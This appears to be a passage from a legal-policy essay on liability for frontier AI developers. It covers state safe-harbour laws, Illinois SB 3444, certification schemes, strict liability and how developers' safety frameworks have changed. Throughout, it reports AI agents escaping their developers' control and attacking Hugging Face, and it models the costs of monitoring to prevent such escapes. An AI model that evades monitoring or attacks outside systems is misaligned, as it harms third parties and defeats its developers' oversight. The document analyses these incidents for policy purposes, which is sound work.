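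Unless a statute provides otherwise, compliance is only evidence of reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu predict that courts will keep deciding what care requires unless legislation expressly assigns that decision to someone else. Legislatures have sometimes done so, and the protection they offer varies widely.

| Law or bill | What earns protection | Effect on an injured person's lawsuit | Status in December 2026 |
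|---|---|---|---|
| Texas product liability law | Meeting a mandatory federal safety standard | Rebuttable presumption for the manufacturer | In force |
| Michigan drug law | Federal approval of the drug | Near-complete immunity | Repealed in 2023 |
| Ohio data protection law | Following a recognised cybersecurity framework | Defence to some data-breach claims | In force |
| Texas AI act | Finding one's own violation, in some cases while following NIST | None | In force |
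| Colorado's 2024 AI act | A risk programme based on NIST or similar | None | Replaced by a law without this protection |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishing and following one's own protocol | Immunity unless the developer was reckless or worse | Not enacted |

### Car seats, diet drugs and data breaches

Texas courts presume that a manufacturer isn't liable for a product's design if the product met the mandatory federal safety standard for the risk that caused the injury. The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

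The Reavis family took the first route in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021). A driver hit their Lexus from behind and the front seats collapsed backwards, throwing the parents into their two young children in the back seat, who suffered serious head injuries. Toyota relied on the federal standard for seat strength. The family persuaded the jury that this standard, which dates from the 1960s and tests a seat with a steady force rather than in a crash, was inadequate. A Texas appeal court held that they had enough evidence to overcome the presumption.

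A developer can't get this presumption by following NIST's framework, because the framework is voluntary. If the federal government made a safety test mandatory, a developer whose model passed it might qualify, provided the court treated the model as a product. An injured person would then have to prove both that the model was defective and that the government's test was too weak.

Michigan went much further for drug companies. Under a 1995 law, a company whose drug the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved was immune from product liability suits, unless it had misled the agency or bribed an official. People who said diet drugs had injured them argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally let a federal agency decide who could sue in Michigan. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that the FDA approves drugs for its own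 purposes, and that the legislature had merely attached a consequence to the agency's decision. The legislature repealed the immunity in 2023.

The case for immunity was stronger for drugs than it would be for AI, because the FDA had reviewed clinical trials of each drug before the company could sell it, while NIST only publishes advice and doesn't approve AI models.

Ohio's 2018 data protection law is a closer precedent, since it rewards companies for following voluntary frameworks. A company sued for failing to prevent a data breach has a defence to tort claims if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and complied with that programme. When a framework changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version. Connecticut's more cautious 2021 version of the law protects compliant companies only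 from punitive damages.

A company can use the Ohio defence against private plaintiffs, but it has to prove that it complied, so a company with thorough written policies that it did not follow could still lose. The defence also covers only the company that failed to keep intruders out. If the datasets that OpenAI's agents accessed contained personal information and Hugging Face's customers sued it in Ohio, Hugging Face might be able to use the defence. OpenAI probably could not, because its own agents were the intruders.

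### What Texas and Colorado offered for following NIST

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It mainly bans companies from building or using AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging suicide or crime, or unlawfully discriminating. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through outside feedback, through testing or by following state guidelines. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review, but only if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The clause is awkwardly drafted, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads it the same way.

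NIST's framework therefore matters less in Texas than it first appears to. A company that finds a violation by testing its model can be protected without having followed any framework, and even perfect compliance with one doesn't protect a company if somebody else finds the violation first.

The Texas act also has a rebuttable presumption that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". This resembles the presumption that Toyota claimed, but companies get it without meeting any standard. It is hard to see what the presumption adds, because the chapter doesn't mention reasonable care elsewhere and most of its bans on companies depend on the company's intent.

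Both protections apply only when the Texas attorney general sues. The act doesn't let injured people sue over a violation, and it gives a developer no defence if those people sue for negligence. Even against the state, the protections have limited value because the attorney general's powers are already limited. A company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and the penalty for a violation that can't be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000. The attorney general also can't seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, and this limit might have ruled out a penalty over the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face.

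Colorado's 2024 act came closer to making NIST's framework a test of reasonable care. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using AI for these decisions could show reasonable care by maintaining a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework. Here, too, only the state could enforce the act, so following the framework would not have protected anyone from an ordinary negligence claim.

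Companies never got to use this protection. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April, in an order that *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes as temporary. In May, the governor signed a replacement that drops both the duty of reasonable care and the defences. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, so the old act may technically remain law for a few more weeks.

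The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes the opposite approach. Complying with it is not a defence to breaking any other law, and existing remedies, including product liability, remain available. Following NIST's framework is therefore still only evidence of reasonable care in a Colorado negligence case.

### The Illinois bill that would have excused carelessness

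Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers from liability to injured people as well as to the state. The protection covered "critical harm", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, acting without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

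Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had followed its protocol before releasing the model. PPC Land (2026) omits the last condition.

That requirement was weak because the bill set no minimum level of safety. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested its models, what thresholds it used and what it "may" do if a model reached a threshold. The developer could choose easy tests and high thresholds. It could also skip the paperwork if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

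A developer could also qualify by following another state's substantially similar framework law. If California's SB 53 counted as similar enough, large developers could have gained immunity in Illinois by doing what California already required of them.

A hypothetical case shows what the bill would have excused. A developer's protocol contains a single test for hacking ability, which asks each new model 20 questions about industrial control systems. Under the protocol, the developer "may consider" extra safeguards if the model gets more than 15 right. The questions are badly out of date, but nobody at the company has noticed. A new model gets 12 right, and the developer publishes the score and releases the model. Months later, an unsupervised agent running on the model breaks into a chemical plant's controls, and 120 people die.

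A better test would have cost $1 million and reduced the chance of such a disaster from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. If the disaster does $1.5 billion of harm, the test would have prevented $1.5 million of expected harm, so a jury could easily find the developer negligent for not running it. Under SB 3444, the 120 families would get nothing from the developer, because it published and followed a protocol and was careless but not reckless. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk.

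If 90 people had died instead, with no other serious injuries and less than $1 billion of damage, the shield would not have applied and their families could have sued for negligence. The developer would therefore have had more legal protection if its carelessness had killed more people. It would also have been better off not checking its own test, because if an engineer had warned managers that the questions were useless and they had ignored the warning, the families could have argued that the company was reckless.

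The bill also required the developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. On a literal reading, a developer that promised to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour could have let the monitoring lapse a month after release and kept its immunity, unless a court found the lapse reckless.

### OpenAI's support for the bill, and its retreat

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified in favor of SB 3444 in spring 2026. A company spokesperson quoted by PPC Land said OpenAI supports "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

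Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when an activity is highly dangerous, and that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused an AI disaster intentionally. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability.

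In May, OpenAI disavowed the shield. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped to coordinate safety rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence about the shield as an endorsement.

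This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Under SB 3444, developers had to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted the shield, so without the shield the bill would have done almost nothing. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The company may have sincerely changed its mind, and it endorsed the stricter SB 315 at the same time, but it had supported a bill whose main effect was to limit its own liability.

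SB 3444 missed a deadline on 22 May and went back to the Senate's assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), where it appears to have stayed. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which doesn't protect developers from negligence claims.

### Would outside certification justify protection?

SB 3444 let each developer set the standard it had to meet. It would be more defensible to protect a developer only if an independent expert had found its precautions good enough. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a "heightened standard of care". Participation would be voluntary, and participating developers would be protected from tort claims when customers misused their models.

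Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not recover from the developer in tort. But the protection wouldn't cover an attack by the developer's own agents, because no customer would have misused anything. Hugging Face could therefore still sue OpenAI even if OpenAI had a certificate.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, was broader. It would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers and given certified developers a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. It doesn't appear to have become law. In 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a bill for a voluntary pilot programme in which "independent verification organisations" would assess AI systems.

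Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, promotes such verification. It argues that juries are badly placed to set standards for AI because they have no expertise of their own and decide what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt. It adds that the technology may have changed so much by the time of the trial that developers can learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Fathom wants experts to set the standard in advance and keep updating it.

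That is a weakness of negligence law, but verdicts also compensate injured people. Whether certification would be fair to them depends on how demanding it is. If the certifier requires everything a reasonably careful developer would do, protection from liability blocks only lawsuits that should fail anyway. If it requires less, some people injured by a developer's carelessness will go uncompensated.

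Competition between certifiers could easily lower the standard. One certifier might require a developer to monitor every agent, at a cost of $10 million a year, while another requires only a written monitoring policy. If both certificates give the same legal protection, a developer has reason to choose the second, and the stricter certifier will lose customers until it relaxes its rules.

There is good evidence that this happens when companies choose and pay the people who check them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more accurately, and the factories they audited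 polluted less.

Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and relies on government oversight of the certifiers to prevent it. He argues that competition could also have benefits, because certifiers could try different methods and reduce costs. Oversight would help if the government removed certifiers that ignored obvious violations. Officials would be less reliable at spotting a standard that was slightly too weak, because they would need much of the expertise that private certifiers are supposed to provide. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a simpler safeguard would be to stop developers from choosing or directly paying their certifiers, though this would remove most of the competition that Ball wants.

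A legislature could also make the protection weaker. Under a rule like the one in *Reavis*, a certificate would create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, and an injured person could rebut it by proving that the certifier's standard was inadequate. Developers would have less certainty than Ball offers, but they would have a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier, because its certificate would be the easiest to challenge in court.

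Immunity might face a constitutional challenge too. The Michigan court upheld the drug law partly because the FDA's purpose in approving drugs was not to decide who could sue. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a private body whose certificates exist largely to protect developers from lawsuits, though states differ in how strictly they limit delegation to private bodies.

### The case for making care irrelevant

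Some campaigners want developers to be liable for a catastrophe even if they took perfect care. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm could come from one event or build up over 12 months.

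These thresholds are close to those in SB 3444, but the result would be the opposite. After the chemical plant disaster, the developer would have to compensate all 120 families, even if it showed that it had followed its protocol, NIST's framework or the practice of every other developer, or that its test had been the best available.

The Institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even when people take precautions. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. The second argument is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on how dangerous frontier AI turns out to be. In the chemical plant case, the families would need access to the company's records, and experts to interpret them, just to learn that the test questions were out of date. They would still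 have to prove that the model caused the disaster, which could be difficult if the agent had used several models.

Strict liability would also change which models a developer chose to release. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and a model still has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, an expected harm of $10 million a year. Negligence law leaves that risk with the victims, because the developer was careful. Strict liability shifts it to the developer, who then has good reason to withdraw the model if it earns a profit of only $8 million a year.

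But a model may be worth far more to the public than it earns for its developer. If the same model also saved hospitals $50 million a year, and the developer received none of it, withdrawing the model would leave society worse off. Supporters of strict liability could reply that the developer can raise its prices. That would work if the hospitals were willing to pay more, but not if many of the benefits went to people who weren't customers.

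A large enough disaster could also bankrupt the developer, leaving it unable to compensate victims. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that requiring AI companies to carry insurance would be a decent step, since insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are. US nuclear operators already contribute to a shared insurance pool, which, according to PPC Land, paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on state bills to increase developers' liability, warns against having the government cover the largest AI losses without regulating developers as strictly as it regulates nuclear plants.

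No state appears to have enacted the Institute's bill. Even if one did, existing negligence law would still apply to smaller losses. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below the bill's thresholds, so a court would still have to ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

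## Do developers write weaker policies if courts hold them to what they write?

Courts that hold developers to their written policies could push them to write weaker ones, but nobody appears to have shown that this has happened. The leading developers have loosened parts of their safety frameworks, mostly citing competition and the difficulty of measuring risk.

In most states, a jury can hear that a developer broke its own policy. A careful company that promises a lot may therefore be in a worse position in court than a careless rival that promises nothing, because the rival has no policy to break.

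### The price of a published promise

Suppose an escaped agent would do $1,000 million of harm, and the chance of an escape is 2 per cent a year. A monitoring system that costs $3 million a year cuts the chance to 1 per cent. Staff keep it running properly only 80 per cent of the time, and during a lapse the chance returns to 2 per cent. Victims prove negligence in 30 per cent of cases, or 70 per cent if the developer broke a published rule.

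| Developer's choice | Cost of monitoring | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $0 | $6.0m | $6.0m |
| Monitoring under an unpublished rule | $3.0m | $3.6m | $6.6m |
| Monitoring under a published rule | $3.0m | $5.2m | $8.2m |

Without monitoring, the expected harm is $20 million a year, and the developer pays 30 per cent of it. With monitoring, the expected harm from accidents is $8 million while the system works and $4 million during lapses. The developer pays 30 per cent of both amounts if its rule is unpublished, but publishing the rule raises its share of the $4 million to 70 per cent.

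The developer saves money by doing nothing, although monitoring would benefit society by reducing the combined cost of expected harm and prevention from $20 million to $15 million.

Publication causes only part of this problem. Even the unpublished monitoring system costs the developer more than having none, because victims rarely prove negligence against a developer that took no precaution. If they succeeded in more than 33 per cent of those cases, unpublished monitoring would be cheaper than none, and if they succeeded in more than 41 per cent, published monitoring would be too.

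The 70 per cent figure may also be too high. Monitoring only halves the risk, so half the accidents during lapses would have happened anyway. Statistics alone would therefore leave a victim just short of showing that the lapse more likely than not caused the accident. But Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax the proof of causation when the breach is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Showing that a developer broke its own published rule could therefore help a victim prove causation as well as breach.

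### Is it safer not to look for danger?

Ramakrishnan argues that liability also discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A developer that tests whether its agents can escape may be able to show a jury that it was diligent. But if the agents do escape, the test records help a victim prove that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. In other industries, regulators counter this by requiring companies to test products or report hazards. Frontier developers face much less regulation of this kind, and the public depends on them to find out what their models can do.

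Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, its logs may show that the criminal used it. But if the developer released the weights for anyone to download, the hospital may never be able to prove which model was involved. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Unlike strict liability, negligence law at least makes the developer worry that a jury will call that choice careless.

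Recent events only partly fit the argument. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face although no disclosure rule required it, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped, an admission that would be very useful to a plaintiff. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about far more losses of control than it told the public. If true, this fits Ramakrishnan's prediction better.

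A company's own promises can discourage it from looking for dangerous capabilities even if nobody sues. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as one justification for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, a model that reached a high capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one.

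### How three frameworks have changed

Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026. The first, in September 2023, committed the company to adding stricter safeguards or stopping if a model crossed a capability threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. It also replaced several numerical rules with general ones.

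Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of these updates, where it admits breaking some of the original rules in small ways. It finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. It concluded, among other things, that its policy needed more flexibility. A plaintiff's lawyer might describe this as breaking a rule and then relaxing it, although Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk.

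In May 2025, Anthropic first put its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards into use and narrowed the security standard that went with them. The standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders generally. It explained that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risks the standard addressed.

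Version 3, in February 2026, was the biggest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes it as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Williams and Freund report that the company dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also turned its commitment to protect model weights against theft by states into an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments", but it did not remove any safeguards already in place.

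Version 3 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must then keep its practices in line with the report or disclose the differences. It now discloses more about its current practices, though it promises less about future ones.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). In the April 2025 rewrite, it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said it would address that risk through its usage rules and by monitoring for misuse. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but noted that OpenAI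 hadn't stated how confident it had to be in its safeguards, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI did act on the clause that requires a pause at the "Critical" level. In August 2026 the company said Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level in hacking, and it paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

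OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives Astra and the Hugging Face attack as the background. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December, although it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. When the new version appears, it will be worth checking whether it changes the pause clause, because OpenAI now knows how burdensome the clause is to follow.

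Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has become weaker in some ways and stricter in others. Google published the first version in May 2024 and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. In the second version, published in February 2025, it warned that it might not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. In the third version, published that September, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped that risk from its own framework, and extended its safety reviews to some internal uses of models.

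Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits, although it had committed to report such information publicly (Ayobami, 2025, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Google said at the time that the release was experimental.

All three companies can weaken their safeguards if rivals don't match them. Anthropic's original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the exception could apply if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and promises more if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system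 without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and still protect the public better than that developer does.

Anthropic's version 3 also includes a promise that pushes toward stronger safeguards. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it. A plaintiff relying on *The T.J. Hooper* would argue for a similar duty.

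### Did fear of lawsuits cause the changes?

The companies' own explanations don't mention liability. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3: it had found it hard to tell when a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It also argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. Google justified its condition about rivals by saying that some safeguards do society much less good unless all relevant developers use them.

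Companies rarely announce that their lawyers asked for weaker wording, so their silence proves little. Anthropic released version 3 less than two months after SB 53 began requiring developers to follow their frameworks, and it now addresses its statutory duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A critic could find the timing suspicious and see the separation as a way to keep the attorney general from enforcing ambitious promises. Anthropic says it wants to keep the main policy focused on the most severe risks, which is also plausible. No court appears to have decided whether the separation would prevent such enforcement.

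The changes are more consistent with competition than with fear of lawsuits. A developer worried about juries would want weaker promises whatever its rivals did, but many of these clauses depend on what rivals do. In version 3, Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, which a lawyer whose main aim was to limit liability would have removed.

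The two motives are hard to separate completely, because a safeguard that rivals have dropped is also legally safer to drop. Drafts and emails showing who asked for each change would be better evidence, and a lawsuit may eventually make some of them public.

### Ways to reduce the penalty

New York courts already exclude internal rules stricter than the law. In the monitoring example, exclusion would cut the cost of a published rule from $8.2 million to $6.6 million, the same as an unpublished one. But it would remove much of the developer's reason to keep its promise. If the jury can hear about the rule, a developer that ignores it all year faces expected damages of $14 million, compared with $3 million if it keeps the rule all year. If the judge excludes the rule, the expected damages for ignoring it fall to $6 million.

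Supporters of exclusion could point to Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If a defendant makes something safer after an accident, the plaintiff can't use the improvement to prove negligence. A judge may admit it for another purpose, such as proving that the precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. One reason for the rule is that defendants might otherwise put off repairs for fear that the repairs would be used against them. A developer might avoid writing a strict policy out of the same fear.

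The analogy to Rule 407 isn't very close. The other reason for the rule is that a later repair is poor evidence of earlier carelessness, because people learn from accidents. A policy written before the accident is much better evidence, since it shows what the developer already knew.

The California Supreme Court has also doubted that large companies respond to this kind of evidence as the rule assumes. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about a vehicle's gearbox, it refused to apply the state's version of the rule to strict product liability. The court thought it unrealistic to expect a mass manufacturer to hold back an improvement, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep the evidence out of one case. That reasoning is more convincing for installing a safeguard than for publishing a rule about it, because a developer can install the safeguard without publishing the rule.

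Rules like 407 protect a developer only in cases about harm that occurred before it adopted new safeguards. If OpenAI publishes its new safeguards as rules and another agent escapes next year, the next victim can argue that OpenAI broke those rules.

Another remedy is to give developers credit for keeping their published rules. If a developer that had kept its rule lost only 10 per cent of cases instead of 30, publishing would cost $6.6 million and would no longer carry a penalty. The developer would also have a stronger reason to keep the rule than under exclusion, because its expected damages would be $1 million in a year when it always kept the rule and $14 million in a year when it never did.

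However, a developer could try to earn the same credit with an empty rule. Suppose it promised to "consider" monitoring, considered it and installed nothing. With full credit it would pay 10 per cent of $20 million, or $2 million, by far the cheapest option. Juries should therefore give credit only for rules that require something worthwhile. An outside certifier could make that judgement instead, if it were independent enough.

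A statute like SB 53 requires developers to publish their policies but leaves them free to promise very little. It could even make monitoring less attractive. The developer in the example could no longer keep its rule unpublished, so it would have to choose between no monitoring at $6.0 million and a published rule at $8.2 million.

Outside standards address this problem more directly. If a recognised standard called for monitoring, and victims of a developer that didn't monitor could then prove negligence in half of cases, doing nothing would cost the developer $10 million. The published rule would then be cheaper, even with the penalty.

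Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider going further after a catastrophe. If a developer had left out a concrete precaution that at least one comparable rival used, and that precaution might have prevented the disaster, the developer would owe penalties or extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable. This would put pressure on companies that do too little and give developers a reason to publicise their best safeguards, since doing so would increase their rivals' legal risk. But if one company mistakenly adopted an expensive precaution, the others could be obliged to adopt it too.

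Ramakrishnan also proposes extra damages against developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, but doubts that any change to liability law would be enough. Ramakrishnan would give regulators or independent experts the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating their risks properly.

### Who wants stronger promises?

In the example, publishing the rule costs the developer $1.6 million a year more than keeping it private. Winning one large customer could make up the difference. A bank that buys AI agents has good reason to ask how the supplier controls them, and it would learn little from a policy full of words like "consider". An insurer that covers the developer would pay many of the damages, so it might charge less if it could check that the developer was following a specific rule. Anthropic has warned that the entire industry might be unable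 to cover a catastrophe, in which case insurance would have less influence over the largest risks.

A company's lawyers may also argue for more care. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence law, a general counsel can tell executives that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection against a ruinous verdict. The general counsel can't make that argument under strict liability.

Publishing a rule can also make staff more likely to follow it. Anthropic reports that its policy helped make safeguards a requirement for launching models, and that complying with it led the company to develop better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content. If publishing the rule raised the monitoring system's uptime from 80 to 95 per cent, the published rule would cost $6.55 million, slightly less than the unpublished rule at 80 per cent.

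Employees may also object if a company weakens its policy. Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. In July 2026, 1,134 AI insiders asked the US government for a way to slow the AI race, according to The Next Web. A developer that abandoned its commitments might therefore find it harder to keep some of the staff it needs.

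Regulators can require every developer to do what one company has promised. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that the ideas behind them later informed the laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer that already pays for a safeguard has a commercial reason to want a law that requires its rivals to adopt it. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for its most capable training runs, and the amendment OpenAI requested in California would require its rivals to monitor their models during training too.
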